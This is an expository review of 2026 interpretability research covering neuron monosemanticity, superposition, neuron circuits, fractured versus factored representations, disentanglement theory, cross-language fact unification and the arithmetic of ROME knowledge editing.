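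A month later, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more careful tests on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) groups the occasions when a neuron is active by the circuits involved, meaning the parts of the model that drive the neuron and the parts that use its output, and calls each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The paper acknowledges that some neurons really are polysemantic, and its appendix includes a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

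They then had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a short description of it, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- Detection: a second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Simulation: a model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description. Ablating a neuron damages the language model's predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This test covered only strong activations.
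- Synthesis: the agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most impressive because it ties the description to the neuron's effect on the model. The detection test is much easier to pass. Almost any passage about Colorado differs from random text in many ways, so "places in the western United States" might do nearly as well as "Colorado". Gurnee and colleagues warned in 2023 that if a probe for politicians only has to separate politicians' names from random tokens, it can't distinguish a politician feature from a feature for people in general. Comparing Colorado passages with passages about Utah or Wyoming, instead of random text, would be a better test of the Colorado neuron.

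*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong post by testingthewaters, points out that people want to interpret models largely to foresee problematic behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The choice of text could also matter here, because good descriptions of how neurons behave on familiar documents may not help much with that. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on malicious prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, on the system prompts that set a model's instructions, and on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also sensibly proposes, as a minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The post contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence that the descriptions would fail on such text, though it does give a reason to check whether they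 hold.

### Whether weak activations matter

Most of a neuron's activations are weak, and descriptions of the neuron fit these worst. If the weak activations hardly affect the model, researchers can ignore them, and most neurons then look easy to describe. But if their combined effect matters, ignoring them leaves out part of the computation.

Tigges and colleagues tested how much a language model relies on its less active neurons by removing them. Their model is a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. For every token, they kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect when their activation was in the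 top or bottom 3% of its range.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this holds for other models. It reversed the test, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token, and six were mixtures of experts.

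Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four dense families, though by very different amounts:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
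|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends are real, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that neurons become more selective as models grow, which makes each one easier to name. Gurnee and colleagues had found something similar in smaller models, where individual features came to depend on fewer neurons on average. But someone who wants to explain a whole prediction has to deal with the number, which is discouragingly high in the largest Gemma model even if every neuron has a perfect description.

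The 92.2% figure also depends on which neurons one counts. The Goodfire model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the team left its neurons intact. Inneratom-ai calculates that, counting these neurons, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces the share it needs to 12%. Both shares are still small, so the correction changes the size of the result more than its direction.

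The router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron in that expert will look specialised in law, even if it would respond to all sorts of other text that the router never sends it. The post found that neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When it grouped the same tokens in two models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity there therefore comes from sorting the text rather than from the neurons themselves. But inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the finding may not apply to it. Cammarata found dense models and mixtures of experts about equally readable.

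The post counts how many neurons a model needs, which doesn't show whether each neuron carries only one concept. A model could need 286,000 neurons that each carry only one. A separate study by inneratom-ai is meant to test the 90% estimate directly by labelling neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

An MLP neuron can only add or subtract a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, its output vector, no matter what activates it. A neuron that seems to respond to a mix of inputs might therefore have a simple output.

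*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that is active in a question about password-cracking software and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", as in John the Ripper, the program, and the Gospel of John. Judged by those inputs alone, the neuron would look clearly polysemantic, and an automatic description of what activates it does not indicate any connection between them.

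Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change at an intermediate layer would change the final output at many positions in text, then averages the results into one fixed translation from the layer to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that very noisy measurements from some positions corrupt the average, and they describe an improved version that works mostly by discarding them.

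Using this tool and switching neurons off, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This answers an older worry that each layer might store features in its own way, which would make neurons in different layers impossible to compare.

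The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so neither confirms the other. The "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers but one output, so a study of inputs would count it as carrying two concepts and a study of outputs would count it as carrying one. Both inputs and outputs matter for editing, because ablating this neuron to stop the model from naming the password cracker would also weaken its answer about the Gospel. A lens that translates vectors into words may also miss effects that no word describes, such as changing which positions a later attention layer attends to.

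Superposition could persist even if each neuron carried just one concept. Oskin's small model has 36,864 MLP neurons, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions. If every neuron added a different concept, the stream would have to hold 48 concepts per dimension, so their directions would have to overlap a great deal.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that a well-trained transformer close to full capacity roughly has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors gives four reasons. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Correcting the errors that superposition introduces would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Finally, a method for splitting a network's weights into components found fewer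 active components in the MLP layers than neurons, so the components would not have had to share neurons.

If Linsefors is right, both camps are partly right. The toy model may describe the stream quite well, because its h resembles the stream in having no activation function act on it. The mistake was to assume that neurons had to mix concepts in the same way. Gurnee's models had early-layer neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases, which is harder to explain on this view, though those models were small and Linsefors's argument is about typical cases.

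### From readable neurons to whole behaviours

Even a good description of every neuron would not explain how the neurons produce an answer together. The best evidence on this predates the dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Most researchers had assumed that neuron circuits would be far larger.

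Their main test was grammatical agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The team estimated how much each neuron contributed to that preference, kept the top contributors and fixed every other neuron at its average activation over the data. The score compares the preference m that remains with the preference in the full model:

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

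Here M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit working normally, and ∅ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. If the preference for "are" were 4 points in M, 3.8 in C and 0 in ∅, the circuit would score 95%. The team also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should remove the preference if the circuit is complete.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse because they used the output of an MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions have already merged, and because they estimated contributions with a noisier method. Circuits built from MLP outputs were about 100 times larger. Neuron circuits also have the advantage of using the model's own parts, whereas an autoencoder only approximates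 the activations and leaves an error that nobody can interpret.

The counts of two hundred neurons for agreement and 286,000 for a token of ordinary text are compatible because they measure different things. The agreement test concerns one choice between two verb forms in sentences built from templates. It holds the other neurons at their averages, which preserves most of what those sentences have in common, so the circuit only has to supply the difference between singular and plural. The larger count is how many neurons a model needs to predict any next token almost as well as it does with all of them, when the rest are set to zero.

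Even the narrow behaviour is hard to follow in detail. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between neurons rather than the neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many to inspect by eye. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit also has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups.

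Their case study shows what such groups might look like. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The team traced 257 neurons that contributed strongly and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including one for Texas, one for saying a capital and one for saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing any other group, except the one about states in general, also altered the top answer in a way that fitted the group's label.

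One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a strong enough effect to test alone. Weakening it made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions of this kind. This neuron is about as close as the neuron studies come to an individually addressable part, with a name, a place in a circuit and a predictable effect. But the experiment measured only answers to questions about capitals, so it gives little information about off-target effects, and most behaviours probably don't depend so heavily on one neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons were generally related to the fact.

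Some practical uses may not require a complete explanation of a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream, without further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered.

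Critics of Cammarata's essay have mostly questioned whether being able to read neurons leads to understanding models. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the reaction, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models is understood and thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. "Hunch" seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests. Hilton's percentage is hard to check, but the Dallas example illustrates Hilton's point. The team could fit only 23 of the 257 neurons it had traced into a clear explanation, and that was for one question with a one-word answer.

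## Whether training separates independent factors or mixes them

A network could be badly organised even if every neuron had a clear description. It might use one set of neurons to add up pencils and another to add up chickens, so improving one wouldn't improve the other. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, call such a representation fractured because it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces. They call a representation entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other. In an image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

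Kumar and colleagues argue against what they call representational optimism, the assumption that a model's internal organisation improves along with its performance. They hypothesise that ordinary training, in which gradient descent reduces the error on one fixed objective, tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each concept and keeps independent concepts apart. In the first section's toy example, the sixteen-neuron network is fractured because it represents "red" four times, while the eight-neuron network is unified and factored.

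### Networks that draw one picture

Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image.

Each hidden neuron also produces one number per pixel, so its activations form a picture too. That picture shows everything the neuron does, because the pixels are the network's only inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so its neurons can't be shown in full this way. A neuron that computes a bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate, for example, appears as a vertical band down the middle of the image. The band is symmetric, so later neurons that use it in place of the raw coordinate can draw both halves of a face with the same weights.

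The well-organised examples come from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated and crossed the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Mutations could change a weight or add a neuron or connection, so the networks started small and grew. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody set an overall target. Visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

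Kumar and colleagues first rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then used gradient descent to train new networks, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to copy the three pictures. Because the architecture was the same, a well-organised solution was available to each new network. After 100,000 training steps, the copies looked the same as the originals.

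In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct hidden pictures, and its other neurons just carry these forward. In the trained network, the hidden pictures are an irregular patchwork, and nothing is symmetrical until the final output.

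### What one weight changes

The team varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. One weight in the evolved skull network changes the height of the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. A single weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually breaks the symmetry or distorts the picture, and in the apple it often alters the stem, body and colour together. The evolved networks are much better suited to local editing, even though no test of outputs could tell them apart from the trained ones.

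Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained networks were tidy in some other basis, with features along directions that don't line up with neurons. They plotted the directions in which the activations vary most, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained networks still looked disorganised, as did networks built only from ReLU neurons, the more usual kind.

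Three pictures are a small sample, and the published figures show selected weights, although the team released the full set. The larger difficulty is that people guided the evolution. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36, well before anything looked like a skull. People tend to like symmetrical pictures, and at every generation they chose among the results of random mutations. A network whose mutations usually produced coherent pictures would therefore have had more descendants. This means the evolved networks had already been selected many times by a test close to changing one weight and looking at the picture, whereas gradient descent never applied that test to the trained networks.

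It is also hard to say which part of Picbreeder was responsible. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which NEAT evolved networks to match fixed Picbreeder images, without any users. These networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that having no target mattered more than the algorithm did. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose images in place of users. That could help isolate the human contribution, but the project aimed to recreate the conditions for discovery, not the quality of the representations.

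Gradient descent can do somewhat better with the right architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed a skull. They scored each network by the share of weights for which it did. They then repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer and retrained what was left. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made the pictures in its hidden layers more symmetrical. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods all scored zero. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell quickly in shallower and deeper networks.

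A weight that did nothing would pass on this score, because changing it would leave the skull intact. The score therefore measures how robust the picture is more than whether anyone could use a weight to control the mouth.

Kumar and colleagues have only indirect evidence for large models. GPT-3 correctly counted nine things in a list of three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese it answered ten all three times. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether its counting mechanisms had merged or whether it had a separate one for each common case. Errors like GPT-3's suggest fracture but don't establish it, because a model with a single adding mechanism could also fail if something else in the sentence about animals interfered.

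### Rewarding activity that compresses

If tidy networks have simple, regular hidden pictures, perhaps training could reward regularity directly. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried this with what they call Unified Factored Organizers, or UFOs. (Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley worked on both this paper and the original one.) A UFO is an autoencoder, a second network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. Here the input is the main network's internal activity, and the narrow layer is only two or four numbers wide. The main network trains on a combined loss:

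total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

The constant λ sets the weight given to compressibility. The main network could score well on compressibility just by making all its activations tiny, so the team rescales them to a fixed spread before the autoencoder receives them. The autoencoder could also learn to reconstruct irregular activity, and then the main network would not have to change that activity. To prevent this, the autoencoder trains only on the activity it already reconstructs best, eventually a tenth to a quarter of the total.

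One version compresses a single neuron's activity across many inputs, which in the picture-drawing networks means compressing the neuron's hidden picture. The other compresses a whole layer's activity on one input. The second should be easier to use on large problems because what it compresses doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs.

When Sheppard and colleagues applied both versions to the Picbreeder butterfly, the hidden pictures were more symmetrical than with ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and both networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The per-neuron version also produced many near-identical neurons, which are regular but do little to keep each concept in one place. The comparison relies on inspecting the hidden pictures. Adding the single-weight test would make it more convincing, since a symmetrical neuron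 could still affect both the wings and the body.

The second experiment has a clearer measure of success. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which is one more than 97. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 problems, and the network trained on half of them. Networks on this task typically learn the training half quickly, fail on the rest for a long time, and then learn to solve nearly all of it fairly quickly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". In one ordinary run, the network mastered the training problems in under 1,000 steps and the others only after about 79,000.

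Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, is the usual way to speed this up. The table gives the median number of steps before a network solved at least 99 percent of the unseen problems, with the number of successful runs out of eight in brackets. The autoencoder compressed either MLP activations or attention weights, which determine how much information one position takes from another.

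| What the autoencoder compressed | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no autoencoder) | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| Each attention connection, across problems | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's attention, one problem at a time | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
| Each MLP neuron, across problems | 48,000 (7) | no median (1) |
| A layer's MLP neurons, one problem at a time | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

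The best method that used weight decay generalised about 12 times faster than weight decay alone. When neither network used weight decay, the best method was 114 times faster, but two of its eight runs never generalised. Compressing a layer's attention one problem at a time was 78 times faster and worked in every run, so it may be the better choice in practice.

These figures count training steps and leave out the computation needed to train the autoencoder. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the autoencoder settings by trial and error, but chose a weight decay at which the comparison network reliably took about 100,000 steps. A different weight decay might have narrowed the gap. Some of the gain also seems to come from limiting how much the activity can vary. In the version that compressed a layer's attention, an autoencoder that kept its random starting weights still cut the median to 33,000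 steps, compared with 41,000 for one trained on all the activity.

The result is good evidence that compressible activity is associated with a general solution. It is weaker evidence about whether training separates independent factors, because the task requires one rule that works for every pair of numbers and has no obvious independent properties to separate.

### Five hidden factors in a transformer

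The clearest evidence against the view that training mixes independent factors comes from *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026). The training data come from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process emits a symbol, and the generator replaces each combination of five symbols with one arbitrary number. Three processes have three symbols each and two have four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 possible tokens. A transformer trained to predict the next token receives only these numbers, and nothing in them indicates that each one stands for five separate symbols.

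To predict well, the network has to keep track of what state each process is probably in. Suppose each process has three possible states. (Two of the five are of a more abstract kind, but they need the same number of dimensions.) There are two ways to store the probabilities:

- A joint representation stores a probability for every combination of states. There are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and the probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. That leaves 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions.
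- A factored representation stores the probabilities for each process separately. Each process needs 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions, so five need 5 × 2 = 10.

If the processes are independent, the joint and factored representations contain the same information, because multiplying the separate probabilities gives the probability of any combination. With ten processes instead of five, the joint count would rise to 59,048 and the factored count only to 20.

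The trained transformers were close to the factored prediction. At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95 percent of the variation in the residual stream. By the end it took 11, compared with a predicted 10 for a factored representation and 135 for a joint one. The main model's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for a full joint representation, but the result also held for streams with 480, so lack of room doesn't explain it.

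Shai and colleagues then varied one process at a time while holding the others fixed, to find the directions each used. The five sets of directions spanned 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so they overlapped only slightly. Each process had its own subspace, roughly perpendicular to the others. This separation was already present in the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors before the first transformer block.

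### What a factored representation loses

A factored representation loses information when the factors are dependent. Suppose there are two hidden switches, each up or down, and the text so far shows that they are in the same position but not which one. A joint representation gives 50 percent to both up, 50 percent to both down and zero to the mixed cases. A factored representation can only record that each switch is up with probability 50 percent. Multiplying these probabilities gives 25 percent for each of the four combinations, so half the probability goes to cases that cannot occur.

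Processes that depend on each other can still be factored if the network can update its estimate for each one separately after receiving a token. In one experiment, Shai and colleagues arranged the five processes in a chain, with each depending on the ones before it in a way that met this condition, and the transformer still factored them.

They broke the condition by replacing a fraction of the tokens with random ones. A genuine token carries information about all five processes, while a random one carries none, and the network can't be sure which it has received. If a token's evidence about one process is unreliable, so is its evidence about the others, so the estimates become correlated. A factored representation then predicts less accurately than a joint one. The transformers' representations nevertheless fell to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps, whatever the amount of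 noise. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually gained dimensions and recovered the missing information. This suggests a bias towards factoring, since the networks factored first even when it made their predictions worse.

Shai and colleagues see their work as a reason for the kind of optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. The two results are easier to reconcile than this disagreement suggests, because the training data were so different. The transformer's data contained the five processes in a huge variety of combinations, which was plenty of evidence that they were separate. The skull was a single picture, and nothing in it shows that the mouth could open while the eyes stay still. Kumar and colleagues accept that examples of a mouth opening and closing might help, but they are impressed that the evolved networks separated the mouth without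 any. They propose training a network on two skulls, then four, then far more, which would be the obvious way to connect the two findings.

The transformer's subspaces are also less convenient than the evolved apple's single weights. Each subspace is spread over many neurons, and Shai and colleagues found them using their knowledge of the five processes. They say that finding such subspaces without that knowledge will require new tools. They also expect separate subspaces to permit precise edits, but they measured only the geometry and did not try any edits.

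### Why the data cannot settle what the factors are

Research on disentanglement tries to find the underlying factors of the data without knowing them in advance, and to give each factor its own part of the representation. Locatello and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general from unlabelled data alone.

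The idea is easiest to follow with two factors. Suppose images of a shape vary in size s and brightness b, two independent quantities that each follow the same bell curve (a normal distribution with mean 0). Now define two new quantities:

p = (s + b)/√2

q = (s − b)/√2

The variables p and q are also independent, and they follow the same bell curve as s and b. A generator that draws p and q at random and computes size and brightness from them produces the same images, with the same frequencies, as one that draws size and brightness directly. A network with one neuron for p and one for q therefore fits the data equally well. But raising p by √2 while holding q fixed makes the shape one unit larger and one unit brighter, so a representation that separates one pair of factors has to mix the other pair.

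The example uses bell curves for simplicity, but a nonlinear version of the same change of coordinates works for other distributions. For two or more independent continuous factors, the theorem shows that infinitely many alternative sets exist. More data can't help choose among them, because they all fit the data equally well. The longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the theorem doesn't cover factors that depend on one another, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result there.

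Separation may still be possible in practice despite the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem doesn't account for structure that real data may have, and that a particular kind of model may naturally converge on one solution rather than another. The theorem does show that learning the intended factors requires labels or other supervision, or assumptions that suit both the model and the data.

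Shai's experiments provided more information for separating the factors than the size and brightness example did. The tokens came in sequences, each hidden process evolved by its own rule, and transformers turned out to favour few dimensions. In Picbreeder, the users' choices provided information of another kind. Each choice carried some information about what people regard as one thing changing, even though users never labelled a mouth. This may be partly why Picbreeder's weights control things that people have names for.

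### Generalising to new combinations

Separation should matter most for combinations that never occurred in training. Uselis and colleagues worked out what form a representation must take for readouts to be right about every combination. They consider k concepts with two values each and a linear readout for each concept, and they require that the readouts' probabilities stay the same after retraining on a different permitted set of examples.

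Under standard training of the readouts, these requirements force the representation into one form. Each input's vector must be a sum of one part per concept:

z(red square) = u(red) + u(square)

The step from red to blue must also be perpendicular to the step from square to circle. Intuitively, if changing the shape also moved the vector along the colour direction, the best boundary between red and blue would depend on which shapes were in the training set. Conversely, a representation with this form is guaranteed to generalise in this setting.

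The permitted training sets can be small. Ten binary concepts have 1,024 combinations, but 11 are enough if they consist of a starting example and ten others that each change one concept. The result also applies to sets of 513 combinations, just over half. A related proof shows that k concepts need at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. Superposition doesn't remove this limit. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear readout must get some combinations wrong, though these may be too rare to matter much.

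Existing image models only partly have this structure. Uselis and colleagues tested the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on images with known concepts, such as shape, size and position. Sums of one component per concept explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average similarity of about 0.1, where 0 is perpendicular, compared with 0.32 in an untrained model. Models that fit the sums better were also more accurate on concept combinations that the readouts hadn't been trained on, but this correlation doesn't show that the structure caused the higher accuracy.

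The theory leaves out relations between things, as Uselis and colleagues acknowledge. If a representation just adds up vectors for red, blue, square and circle, a picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same vector as one of a blue square and a red circle. A network needs more than a list of separate concepts to tell the two pictures apart.

### One fact in two languages

Fracture, as opposed to entanglement, is easiest to study when the same fact appears in two forms. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about two million parameters on invented facts, such as a person's city of birth, written in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. The models answered more than 99 percent of questions correctly in the language in which they had learned the fact. Their accuracy in the other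 language ranged from 40 to 100 percent, a difference that testing in the original language did not show.

What distinguished the models was whether a fact produced similar activations in both languages. Blum and colleagues measured this with a unification score:

Unification = average of sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)

X and Y are the sets of activations for the same fact in the two languages, and sim is the average similarity between members of two sets. A score near 1 means that changing the language makes little difference to the activations. Across training runs, the score had a 0.97 correlation with accuracy in the other language. Early in training, models that later transferred poorly went through a phase in which sentences in the same language had more similar activations than sentences about the same fact.

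Blum and colleagues identified two causes. The first is how informative the language is. If one city comes up mostly in one language, recognising the language helps the model guess the city before it has learned who was born where. The team tested this by adding new facts to the training data. Transfer improved when the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages, and declined when the same number of additions made the imbalance worse. The improvement occurred even when no fact appeared in both languages, so translated examples aren't the only way to get a shared representation.

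The second cause is how easily the model can recognise the language. The two languages normally shared only names, cities and years, so almost any word identified the language. Splitting the text into single characters made the language harder to recognise, and Blum and colleagues found that this, too, affected whether the representations merged. One model was perfect across languages for years but not for cities, even though it was perfect for both within each language, so a network can merge its representations for one kind of fact without doing so for another.

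### Whether unification needs special conditions

The philosopher David Freeborn has tried to explain results of this kind with a single account. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that deep networks often understand what they model, in the sense that they contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable predictions. But this understanding is only weakly unified, which Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that this happens because there are many ways to fit the same data, training usually finds a patchwork first, and there is little pressure to unify it once the predictions are good enough. Unification typically requires a strong preference for simpler solutions and a regularity that the network can discover.

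Modular arithmetic, Freeborn's own example, fits this well. Sheppard's networks memorised the training problems long before they generalised, and weight decay, which favours simpler solutions, shortened the delay by a factor of about 13. But all eight networks without weight decay or an autoencoder also generalised eventually, so unification didn't require an explicit preference for simplicity.

The language experiments support the idea that unification is conditional, but they suggest a different condition. The facts were equally regular in every dataset, but the datasets differed in whether the language offered a useful shortcut early in training. Freeborn's account would need to cover such shortcuts, because a network can settle into separate representations while it is still learning, before its predictions are good enough for the pressure to fade.

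Shai's transformers are harder for Freeborn's account to explain. They learned the factored solution within a few hundred steps, without weight decay, and some later moved away from it. If training usually produces a patchwork first, this is the wrong order. Freeborn could reply, and may well be right, that both conditions held because the data were unusually regular and transformers have a built-in preference for few dimensions. But if any network that ends up unified counts as having had a strong enough preference for simplicity, the account can't be falsified. Researchers need a way to measure that preference before they look inside the trained network.

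Sheppard and colleagues suggest a more testable possibility for large language models, which is that topics with plenty of training data become unified while thinly covered ones stay fractured. They point to orderly internal structures that other researchers have found for counting, colours and days of the week. As evidence of fracturing, they cite a test in which rewording prompts without changing their meaning reduced GPT-5's success at following instructions by 18.3 percent. Neither finding comes from comparing well-covered and thinly covered topics within one model. Researchers could make that comparison with Blum's unification score, using pairs of sentences that express the same fact, with some pairs about common subjects and others about obscure ones.

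## Why editing one fact changes others

Knowledge editing tries to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. If the model represents that fact separately in two languages, an edit in one may leave the old version in the other. An edit may also change other facts that share the same representation. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME changes one weight matrix in one MLP layer, and the arithmetic of that change explains many of the side effects.

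### An MLP layer as a memory

Researchers often describe an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. In the version that Zhang and colleagues present, a neuron's input weights are its key and its output weights are its value. ROME applies the same idea to the whole layer. The key k is the list of all the neurons' activations at one token position, and the value v is what the layer adds to the stream there. The table of output weights, W, turns one into the other:

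Wk = v

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME takes k from the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over several short texts placed before the name. It then finds v by gradient descent, adjusting the layer's output until the model completes the sentence with "Rome". Finally, it needs a new table that gives v for k while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. If the squared changes over a sample of ordinary text measure the disturbance, the best solution adds this to W:

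ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the key covariance, which reflects how often different keys occur in the sample and how much they overlap. The term v − Wk is the correction to the output for k. The rest of the formula sets how much of that correction each key gets, and the division ensures that k gets the full correction. The change is "rank-one" because it moves every key's output along the same line, by different amounts.

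Two dimensions are enough to show the problem. Let W and C both be the identity table, so that the layer returns each key unchanged and the sampled keys are uncorrelated. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to give (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). The correction is (0, 1), and the formula gives:

ΔW = [0 0; 1 0]

The edited layer now returns (1, 1) for the first key, as intended. But for a second key, (0.8, 0.6), it used to return (0.8, 0.6) and now returns (0.8, 1.4). That output has changed by (0, 0.8) because the second key's overlap with the edited key is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The output for a key with no overlap, such as (0, 1), doesn't change.

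The covariance can limit the change to the second key's output if that key is common. Suppose the sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the second key, (0.8, 0.6), nine times. The second key's output then shifts by only 0.19, but the output for (0, 1) shifts by −1.02. Holding the second key's output fixed would shift the output for (0, 1) even more. The table gives the shift in the second number of each key's output; the first number never changes.

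| Key | Uncorrelated keys | Second key nine times as common | Second key held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited fact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

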